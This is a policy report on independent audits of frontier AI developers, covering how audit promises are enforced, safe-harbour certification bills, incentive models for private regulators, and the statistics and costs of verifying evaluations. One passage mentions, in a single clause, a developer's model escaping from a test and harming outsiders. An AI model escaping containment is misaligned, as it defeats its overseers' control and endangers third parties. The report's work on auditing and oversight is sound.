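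The FTC's first case against Facebook is a useful precedent because it also concerned broken assurances, but Facebook's users had an obvious stake in their privacy. The FTC would have to show that a promise about evaluators could affect customers' decisions. That is plausible for a hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier, but less so for someone using a free chatbot. Even if the FTC won, it generally could not fine a company for a first deception.

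California could seek a fine immediately under SB 53. But a company that sincerely meant to keep its promise could invoke the good-faith exception, and the maximum fine of $1 million is small compared with what a frontier developer might save by keeping evaluators away from an embarrassing problem.

Breaches of some promises would also be easier to prove than others. What counts as "employee-like access" is open to dispute, because even employees can't see everything. The promise to hire an outside auditor by 31 December is much harder to dispute. If a company has not hired one by January but tells customers that it has honoured the accord, a regulator needs little more than the date on a contract to show that the claim is false. This makes specific promises more useful to the public, but also riskier for the companies that make them.

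A developer could make its promise more enforceable by writing it into its safety framework. SB 53 already requires the framework to cover third-party assessment, and a developer that broke the promise could no longer rely on the good-faith exception. If Anthropic's framework guaranteed METR's current access, California could seek a fine if Anthropic withdrew it. From 2028, the Illinois auditor would also have to check whether Anthropic had kept the promise.

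The company could still change the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons. Developers have made such changes. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticised Anthropic because the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk.

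Investors may be better protected than customers. If a company told shareholders that independent evaluators could publish freely while it was blocking their reports, the SEC could fine it even if it was not already under an order, as the SEC did with Facebook in 2019. Anthropic has filed with the SEC for a stock-market listing.

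## Proposals to trade audits for protection from liability

Governments can offer developers something in return for accepting outside audits. In the best-known proposals, this is a safe harbour, a legal rule that shields a company from some liability if it meets set conditions, in this case passing an audit. The proposals would give up some enforcement, mainly lawsuits by injured people, to get more auditing, whereas Illinois and the EU use audits in addition to fines.

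### Private regulators that compete for clients

The idea goes back to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), although its scheme has no safe harbour. *Regulatory Markets* proposes that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve. Governments would then license private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes. Every company covered would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. Hadfield is a legal scholar and Clark works at Anthropic.

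The proposal is meant to solve two problems. Legislators struggle to turn goals into technical requirements quickly enough, and leaving the standards to industry lets private firms make value judgements that belong to elected governments. Competition should push the private regulators to invent cheaper and better ways of checking. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, argues that competition shouldn't lower standards, because a regulator that fails to achieve the required outcomes would lose its licence.

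This safeguard works only if the government can measure the outcomes. A bank's records can reveal a fraud rate fairly quickly, but catastrophes are too rare for a few years of records to reliably distinguish a careful regulator from a lax one. Suppose each client of a careful regulator has a 0.5% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and each client of a lax one has a 2% chance. If both regulators oversee four developers for five years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is 90% for the careful one and 67% for the lax one.

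### Why paying for catches fails

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government could keep private regulators vigilant. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good evaluation tools. AI companies see that decision, then either develop their systems safely or skip precautions to reach the market sooner. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and some are safe only if their regulator is thorough. The government doesn't make choices in the model, but it sets the regulators' reward.

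In the main example, thorough regulation costs one unit more than superficial regulation, say $1 million per client. It catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while superficial regulation never does. The government can offer $1.2 million per client in either of two ways:

- Under a "bounty" incentive, it pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company.
- Under a "vigilant" incentive, it pays every regulator in advance and takes the money back from one that misses an unsafe company.

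Suppose the companies behave safely only under a thorough regulator. With a bounty, the thorough regulator deters its clients, catches nobody and loses $1 million. It does better by being less thorough, but then the companies return to unsafe development. With the vigilant incentive, the thorough regulator keeps the $1.2 million and makes $200,000 after costs, while the superficial one must return the money and makes nothing.

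Bova and colleagues then let regulators and companies copy their more successful rivals. Under bounties, companies ended up behaving as if there were no regulators. Under vigilant incentives, many regulators invested in good tools, though some grew complacent once their clients were behaving safely. A government inspector with the same 60% detection rate deterred more unsafe development but also slowed companies down in cases where faster development would have been better for society.

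In the model, every company must have a regulator, companies can see how thorough it is, and no one bribes or captures it. The most demanding assumption is that the government discovers whatever the regulators miss. If it discovers only a share d of the misses, thoroughness is profitable only when d times the advance payment exceeds $1 million. With a payment of $1.2 million, the government has to discover more than 83% of the misses. If it discovers one in four, the payment has to exceed $4 million. Bova and colleagues accept that the scheme needs a government able to monitor AI companies independently, and they regard private and public regulation as complements.

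The model doesn't include lawsuits, so it can't show whether a safe harbour would work. But it suggests that a certifier should lose something when it misses a danger, as well as earn something when it finds one.

### Which lawsuits a certificate would block

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary oversight with a safe harbour. The government would license several competing private bodies, and a developer could ask one of them to certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect the developer from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for injuries and losses, when customers misuse its models.

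The plan would not block claims under consumer protection law. The FTC could still bring a case against a certified developer that falsely advertised a 99% refusal rate. But if a customer used the developer's model to culture a pathogen, the victims could not sue the developer. The plan also would not protect a developer whose own model escaped from a test and harmed outsiders, so it would not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion.

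Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that calls such certifiers independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), notes that Fathom hoped to become a certifier under the bill and considered itself one of the few organisations likely to qualify. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* states that the group is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from corporations, including AI labs. This funding makes Fathom more independent of developers, but it still had an interest in a law that would create demand for its services.

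| Proposal | Who licenses the certifier | What the certifier checks | Effect on lawsuits | How a developer loses protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | A government body | The developer's standard of care | Blocks tort claims over customers' misuse | Reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or loss of the certificate |
| SB 813, March 2025 | California's Attorney General | Models and applications, and the care taken over them | Blocks nearly all claims for injury or property damage | Intentional misconduct |
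| SB 813, May 2025 | California's Attorney General | Specific models and applications | Courts presume that the developer took reasonable care | Evidence to the contrary |
| SB 813, as signed in 2026 | California's Government Operations Agency | Risks, and controls needed to comply with state law | Blocks none; an audit counts as evidence | Not applicable |
| Ohio's HB 628 | Ohio's Attorney General | Whether a model or application reduces specific risks enough | Courts presume no liability for injuries from those risks | Strong proof of misconduct that caused the injury |

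The first version of SB 813 went much further than Ball's plan because it protected both the developer of a certified product and the businesses that used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts cars that use it on the road anyway. If one of those cars killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer.

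McNerney agreed to replace this near-immunity with a presumption that a victim could overcome, and the committee approved the bill 10 to 0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Lawmakers later dropped the presumption too.

Governor Newsom signed the narrowed bill on 9 September 2026. It gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), and doesn't require any developer to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone sues an audited developer over harm, an audit done to an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. IVOs may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result.

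### The successors in 2026

The idea of IVOs has spread further than that of the safe harbour. Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would originally have licensed IVOs without protecting developers from lawsuits. The version that the governor signed in April only requires a legislative commission to evaluate the idea, according to Fathom (2026). Fathom also reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme.

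Ohio's HB 628 keeps the original bargain. Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) records two committee hearings in March.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June that required large developers to be audited twice a year and offered a liability shield to the independent verification organizations (IVOs), not the developers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the very largest developers must retain a licensed IVO or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and it mentions no shield for developers. Trahan outlined the revised version in November but had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

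### Predictability, speed and a reason to volunteer

Supporters argue that a certificate would make the law more predictable, because a developer today can't know what a jury will consider careless, while a certifier could tell it in advance which tests to run and which safeguards to install. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, replied that a company can already defend itself by showing that it followed a good standard. The signed version of SB 813 largely adopts this position. The law gives developers less certainty, but a court can still decide that the certifier's standard was too weak.

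Certainty can also make developers less careful. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits over customers' misuse to cost it $50 million a year, and a $15 million safeguard would reduce that by $20 million. A liable developer would save money by installing the safeguard, but one with a complete shield would save money by installing only what the certifier demands. The certifier may know less than the developer and never ask for the safeguard.

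The second argument is that private bodies can update standards faster than legislatures. This is plausible, since Ball notes that developers already change some models almost weekly. Under Ohio's H.B. 628, an IVO could apply new testing rules as soon as it notified the Attorney General, who would have six months to reject them (Maisva, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, 2026). But the new rules could be weaker than the old ones, and developers could rely on them in the meantime. Faster standards also don't depend on a safe harbour. The FRONTIER Act would use private certifiers too, but would require the largest developers to hire them.

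Finally, a safe harbour gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits where lawmakers can't agree to require them. That incentive looks less important than it did in 2025, because Illinois has since passed a law requiring audits, and Anthropic and OpenAI have invited evaluators in without getting legal protection in return. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed SB 813 even when it offered near-immunity, partly because they thought it gave industry too little say. Still, a safe harbour might attract smaller developers that the Illinois law doesn't cover.

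Another possible advantage of the trade is that the threat of losing the shield works as a penalty. If protection is worth $50 million a year and a certifier has a 60% chance of catching a false test result, a developer that lies would lose $30 million on average. That would deter a lie worth $20 million, which a $1 million fine would not. But the threat is this strong only because the shield saves the developer $50 million that it would otherwise owe, mostly to victims. The threat also works only if the certifier is willing to withdraw a paying client's certificate.

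### Shopping for a lenient certifier

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a race to the bottom, in which certifiers lower their standards to win clients. Gujarat's pollution audits show how serious this problem can become when companies choose and pay their own auditors. A safe harbour would make a lenient certifier even more valuable, because its certificate would also protect the client in court. Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably.

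The main reply is that the government can revoke a lax certifier's licence. Under Ohio's bill, the Attorney General must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified causes a material harm of the type the IVO was licensed to prevent, although the IVO may get a chance to fix the problem first. This resembles the vigilant incentive, but it can also punish careful certifiers, because a model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests will still help with some of them.

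The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) handles this better. If models that an IVO verified prove inadequately protected, the IVO can keep its licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a strong reason to report the weaknesses it finds.

Under Ball's plan, revoking a certifier's licence would end the liability protection of every developer it had certified. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers with a poor reputation. But the government might hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so exposed much of the industry to lawsuits at once.

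### Evidence and compensation

Lawsuits can uncover internal documents showing that managers knew about a danger. The first version of SB 813 would probably have let a developer end most cases early by producing its certificate, before anyone saw those documents. Regulators would have lost evidence too, because documents from private lawsuits sometimes reveal false statements that a public authority can punish. An attorney general could still have issued subpoenas, but would have needed some reason to investigate.

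Audits could replace some of this evidence if certifiers kept good records and investigators could get them. Virginia's original bill would have made IVOs keep all their assessment records for ten years. Ohio's ten-year rule covers only the documents behind an IVO's annual report.

Blocking misuse claims harms victims more directly, because it can leave them with only the person who misused the model to sue. If a hacker with $50,000 uses a model to cause $100 million in damage, the victims can recover at most 0.05% of their losses from the hacker. The usual defence of blocking these claims is that the person who misused the model should pay, just as fraud victims sue the caller and not the phone company.

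Ball's plan allows for a limit on the shield, for example at $500 million in property damage, above which developers would get weaker protection or none. That would preserve claims over the worst disasters but still block smaller ones, which a large developer could most easily afford to pay. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would help, but Ohio's bill includes neither.

### Losing protection after a false statement

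Supporters can reply that a dishonest developer would lose its shield. Ohio's bill removes the shield for reckless misconduct, misleading the IVO, hiding newly discovered risks or ignoring corrective action that the IVO prescribed, among other grounds. But Maisva explains that the victim must prove one of these grounds by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than usual in civil cases, and must also prove that the misconduct caused the injury.

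Suppose a developer tells its IVO that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with culturing pathogens, when the true rate is 91%. A user gets help on his first attempt and injures several people. The model helps with nine requests in 100, and a model that matched the claim would have helped with only one of those nine. So there is an 89% chance that a model matching the claim would have refused him, which might be enough for a court to find that the shortfall caused the injuries.

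The case is much weaker if the user made 100 attempts, because even a model that truly refuses 99% of such requests would probably have helped him at least once. The developer could keep its liability shield even if everyone agreed that it had lied to its certifier.

Ohio could avoid this result by removing liability protection from any developer that materially misled its IVO, whether or not the deception caused the injury. Victims would still have to prove ordinary negligence.

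## What it costs to verify an AI evaluation

An audit report or certificate is only as reliable as the checking behind it. Repeating a simple test of a chatbot can cost a few hundred dollars, while a thorough audit of a frontier developer can cost millions of dollars a year, mostly because it takes skilled people a long time.

### Six costs and who bears them

| Cost | What it covers | Who usually bears it |
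|---|---|---|
| Computing | Running the model, and often a second model that marks its answers | The developer if it gives free access, otherwise the evaluator's clients or funders |
| Expert labour | Planning tests, reading records, interviewing staff and writing the report | The developer if it pays a fee, otherwise donors or taxpayers |
| Secure access | Supervised rooms, locked-down laptops and monitoring | Both sides |
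| The developer's staff time | Finding records and answering questions | The developer |
| Delay | Sales that the developer loses if a release waits for the auditor | The developer and its customers |
| Auditor liability | Compensation or insurance in case the auditor misses a danger or leaks a secret | The auditor, who adds it to the fee; without liability, whoever gets hurt |

Computing is the easiest of these costs to measure because developers charge for it by the token, a word fragment that a model reads or writes. AI companies give METR a significant number of free tokens, so a developer that withdrew them would make METR's work more expensive. *Funders*, by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, lists a $600,000 grant to the nonprofit for computing in July 2026.

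Expert labour is harder to buy. METR's *Updates* reports roughly $71 million in commitments, enough for some 70 audits at $1 million each if METR did nothing else. But Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding. If every developer needs an auditor at once, fees may rise faster than the number of people who can do the work.

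The more secrets an evaluator holds, the more it spends on security. After attackers stole one of METR's access keys, METR brought in a security consultant, searched its systems for further damage, tightened its rules for staff and contractors, and expanded its monitoring (METR, 2026).

Delay can cost a developer more than all the other expenses of an audit combined. A developer with yearly revenue of $500 million, the threshold in the state laws, earns about $9.6 million a week. If a three-week audit held up all sales, the developer would lose or postpone $29 million in revenue, at least 48 times the price of a basic audit. That is an upper limit, because older models would stay on sale. The yearly audit in Illinois doesn't delay releases, so it costs developers less, but it can find a problem only after customers have the model.

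Liability can also raise the price of an audit. If an auditor has a 1% chance of missing a problem that would cost it $50 million in compensation, it must charge another $500,000 to break even. Illinois imposes no penalty on auditors, which keeps fees down but leaves other people to bear the losses from their mistakes.

### From recounting results to building a new test

Checking the arithmetic is the quickest way to verify a test result. If a developer hands over 1,000 logged answers, an auditor can recount the ones marked as refusals in minutes. Re-marking every answer at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. These checks expose miscounts and generous marking without running the model again, but they don't show whether the logs are genuine or complete.

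Rerunning a sample tests whether the model behaves as recorded in the logs. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers check new versions of more than 70 published tests. They run the whole test when they can afford to, but often use a random subset that costs at most $100 or covers 10% to 20% of the questions. A new version passes if its result is within 5% of the original. Larger gaps are fairly common, often because the original researchers did not publish settings such as how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers. An auditor would need these settings from the developer before treating a gap as suspicious.

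This procedure suits its purpose of catching faulty software, but it would be a poor way to check a safety claim. A refusal rate of 97% is within 5% of a claimed 99%, but it means three times as many failures. At $5 per run, $100 buys only 20 runs, and if the true failure rate is 3%, there is a 54% chance that none of them will show a failure.

The cost of rerunning a whole test varies enormously. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, test how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. One AI model plays 100 different users, twice each, and another marks the conversations. Testing one company's chatbot costs about $220. Tests of agents cost more, because an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives these figures for one pass through a test:

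| Test | What the agent does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customer service | $0.31 to $180 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that require research and tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The wide ranges come from differences in the model, its token budget and its scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score. On one test of web browsing, an agent that cost $1,577 completed 40% of the tasks, while another completed 42% for $171. An auditor checking whether the developer reported its result correctly therefore has to use the developer's scaffold and budget. To find out whether the result understates the danger, the auditor should also try other scaffolds and budgets.

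Rerunning a test also reproduces its faults. Hugging Face notes that an agent that did nothing would have passed 38% of the original TAU-bench airline tasks. Rerunning the tasks would only have confirmed that score. To find such a fault, someone has to read the tasks and ask what passing them shows.

Designing a new test is the most expensive job. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test whether AI agents can hack into well-defended systems. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt, and its fastest run used about $50 in tokens, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

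If five people at $20,000 a month each built the network in five months, their labour cost $500,000, which would pay for about 3,000 typical attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra. An outside security company helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Even so, a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Now that two models have solved the network, AISI can no longer use it to tell which of them is the better hacker, so the next comparison may need a harder test.

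### How many runs it takes

Suppose a developer claims that its model fails on 1% of runs, and an auditor wants to detect a true rate of 3%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest developer (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of catching a false claim (the power). The normal approximation, which treats the number of failures as if it followed a bell curve, gives the number of runs:

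n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 236

That is about 240 runs. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard normal values for 5% significance in a one-sided test and for 80% power.

In 240 runs, the auditor should see about 2.4 failures if the claim is true and 7.2 if the true rate is 3%. The auditor would reject the claim after six or more failures. The approximation is slightly optimistic, since an exact calculation gives this rule a 3.5% chance of rejecting a true claim and a 73% chance of rejecting the claim when the true rate is 3%. Raising that 73% to 80% takes about 260 runs.

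At $5 a run, 240 runs cost $1,200. Five dollars a run is realistic for many tests, since one large comparison of agents cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each.

Long tasks are much more expensive. The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, 240 runs would cost $40,320 and take 154 days one after another, or about eight days on 20 copies of the network. With the slower GPT-6 Astra, at a median of $429, the same number of runs would cost about $103,000. These sums exclude the cost of building the network and paying people to review what the agents did.

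AISI needed only 12 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra because it wanted to know whether the model could break in at all, which a single success would show. Twelve successes out of 12 are much weaker evidence of reliability, since they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% at the 95% confidence level. Verifying that something almost never happens therefore takes far more attempts than verifying that it can happen.

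| Claimed failure rate | True rate to detect | Runs needed | At $5 a run | At $168 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 33 | $165 | $5,500 |
| 1% | 3% | 240 | $1,200 | $40,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 790 | $4,000 | $133,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,400 | $12,000 | $403,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 24,000 | $120,000 | $4 million |

A developer that claimed a 99% refusal rate when the true rate was 91% would be easy to catch. The 33 runs in the table come from an exact calculation. Small exaggerations and rare failures take many more runs to detect. If the true failure rate stays at three times the claimed rate, a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many runs.

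These figures are correct only if the runs are independent. Suppose the auditor runs 24 tasks ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5. The 240 runs contain only as much information as 44 independent ones. Writing more tasks would solve this, but it replaces a computing cost with a labour cost. The auditor still needs to repeat tasks when checking a claim about consistency. Running the $40,000 comparison eight times, which Hugging Face considers enough for statistically credible results, would cost about $320,000.

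### Cheaper testing and its limits

An auditor can save money by stopping a test early. If six failures are enough to reject the claim, the auditor can stop at the sixth, which would take 60 runs on average for a model that fails 10% of the time. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a free tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public tests, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. But the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because a single rare success may be what a safety test is meant to find. The reduction will therefore probably be smaller for the rarest failures, where auditors need it most.

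Shorter versions of existing tests save even more. One method cuts a test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, which is accurate enough to rank models but not to distinguish a 1% failure rate from 3%. The savings are smaller for agent tests, which researchers have cut by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 without changing the ranking much, compared with 100 to 200 for some question-and-answer tests.

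Auditors can also save money by giving each agent fewer tokens, but this can make a dangerous model look safe. In experiments with large token budgets, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit changed both the measured ability of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. If a developer claims that its model can't break into a network, an auditor who stops every attempt after two hours might confirm the claim only because the model ran out of time.

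An auditor can use a cheap AI model to mark every answer and have experts re-mark a random sample. The auditor can then use the experts' corrections to estimate the cheap model's error across the whole set. This makes good use of scarce experts, as long as the sample includes enough failures to show how the cheap model marks them.

### When a random sample is enough

Partial checks work best when the auditor is looking for false records. Suppose a developer reports 990 refusals in 1,000 answers, but the true number is 970 because 20 answers were marked incorrectly. An expert who re-marks a random 100 answers has an 88% chance of finding at least one of the errors, and re-marking 200 raises the chance to 99%. Even one wrong mark is evidence that the record is false, whereas one failure in a new run doesn't disprove the developer's claim, since that claim allows for 1% failures.

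Re-marking 100 answers at five minutes each takes about eight hours, so even a small regulator could do it. The developer must hand over the complete records before it learns which ones the auditor will choose. Otherwise it could correct or remove the chosen records.

Random checks are much weaker when the deception involves a single item. If one of 1,000 records is false, a random check of 100 has a 10% chance of finding it. Sampling also can't show whether the list of tests is complete, because an auditor can't draw a test that is missing from it. In both cases, the auditor needs separate evidence, such as billing records that show how much computing the company used and interviews with the staff who ran the tests.

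Checking a random sample of test results can replace checking them all, but only if the fine for reporting a false result is large enough. Suppose a developer publishes 20 results, and rerunning each test costs $40,000. Checking all of them costs $800,000. Checking four costs $160,000, but if one result is false, there is an 80% chance of missing it. To deter a lie worth $20 million to the developer, the fine would then have to be at least $100 million, even if a rerun always exposed the lie.

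No amount of sampling helps if the test measures the wrong thing, such as how a model responds to blunt requests that almost any model would refuse. If the worst outcome is a catastrophe, a few hundred successful runs are also poor evidence that it won't happen, so the auditor has to examine the safeguards that would stop it.

### Four assurance levels and their prices

An audit covers much more than one test result. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They estimate the price of an audit at these levels "with very high uncertainty", and give a single estimate for the top two.

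| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of the model and some internal information | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; samples of test logs, internal documents and interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | About $1 million or more |
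| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large training runs that the company did not disclose | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything outside the model. After three weeks of testing, the auditor could report finding no evidence of a dangerous ability, but could not report that the company follows its own rules. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one on sale. At AAL-3, auditors have the authority to examine any part of the company, and AAL-4 is meant to convince even someone who expects the company to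 cheat.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. The prices for both are therefore forecasts, because neither level of audit was available yet.

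An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't deceiving it, so the audit is good at catching careless claims and selective reporting but may miss a well-organised lie. Detecting most cases of deliberate concealment requires AAL-3. A regulator that sets penalties by assuming a 60% chance of catching false claims therefore needs to know which kind of false claim it means and which level of audit it is paying for.

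Cheaper computing wouldn't reduce these prices much. The 240-run test would account for only 13% of a $300,000 audit even at $168 a run, and 0.4% at $5 a run. Automation could help more if it reduced the time people spend reading records. But Brundage and colleagues warn that growing risks may justify spending more on computing for audits, which could cancel out the savings.

### What other compulsory checks cost

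The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that verifying a high-risk system's conformity would cost its supplier €3,000 to €7,500. Meeting the requirements would cost another €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth about €170,000. Together, these costs are between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The estimate covers ordinary products such as hiring tools, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of auditing a frontier developer.

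New York City's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act let the company and its auditor agree on the audit's price. The bias audit required in New York mainly involves calculating ratios, so a low price for one would not suggest a low price for the EU's platform audit, which covers dozens of duties.

American experience with financial controls suggests the auditor's fee may be the smaller part of the cost. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to report every year on whether their controls over financial reporting work. In 2003 the SEC estimated that this would cost the average company $91,000, excluding the auditor's fee. Two years later, Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies and found that compliance had cost them an average of $4.36 million in the first year. Auditors' fees made up $1.3 million of this, and the rest went to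 staff time, consultants, software and similar expenses.

The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the surveyed companies were large, with average revenue of about $5 billion. First-year costs also include fixing old problems. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, at companies that lost their exemption from having an auditor check these controls. Still, if AI audits followed the pattern of the 2005 survey, a developer that paid an auditor $1 million would spend more than $2 million in addition to that fee.

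### Audit prices, revenue and fines

Large developers can afford these sums. For a company at the states' $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue and continuous oversight at $5 million a year costs 1%. At $10 billion in revenue, the figures are 0.01% and 0.05%. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would have to spend 6% of it on even the cheapest AAL-1 audit, which is a good reason to limit compulsory frontier audits to large companies.

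Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for the first audit it skips and up to $3 million for later ones. An AAL-1 audit costs less than the $1 million maximum, an AAL-2 audit costs about the same, and an AAL-3 audit could cost more than $3 million. The law doesn't specify an assurance level, but its rules on access and internal controls require more than a test of the model. A developer that cared only about money would buy the cheapest audit that met those rules.

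Low fines also make thorough audits a poor investment if deterrence is the only goal. Suppose a $1 million audit raises the chance of catching a false claim from 10% to 60%. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the audit raises the expected fine for lying by at most $500,000, half the audit's cost. Under the AI Act, where the maximum is €300 million for a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the increase is up to €150 million. A state with low fines can still justify the audit if it uncovers dangers that the developer would want to fix or gives customers a reason to trust an honest company.

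High verification costs are also an argument for public auditors. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared audits in nine high-risk industries, including aviation and nuclear security. Governments were more involved where checks were expensive, information was sensitive, and outsiders could suffer serious harm. The comparison doesn't show whether the audits worked well. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in the most sensitive tests of models and leave most reviews of company management to private firms under public supervision.

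They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff for this, funded by a mix of public money and industry fees. At $250,000 per person, 200 staff would cost $50 million a year. If ten large developers split this equally, each would pay $5 million, about what private auditing at AAL-3 costs. Unlike with private auditing, they could not choose the auditor or withhold next year's fee.
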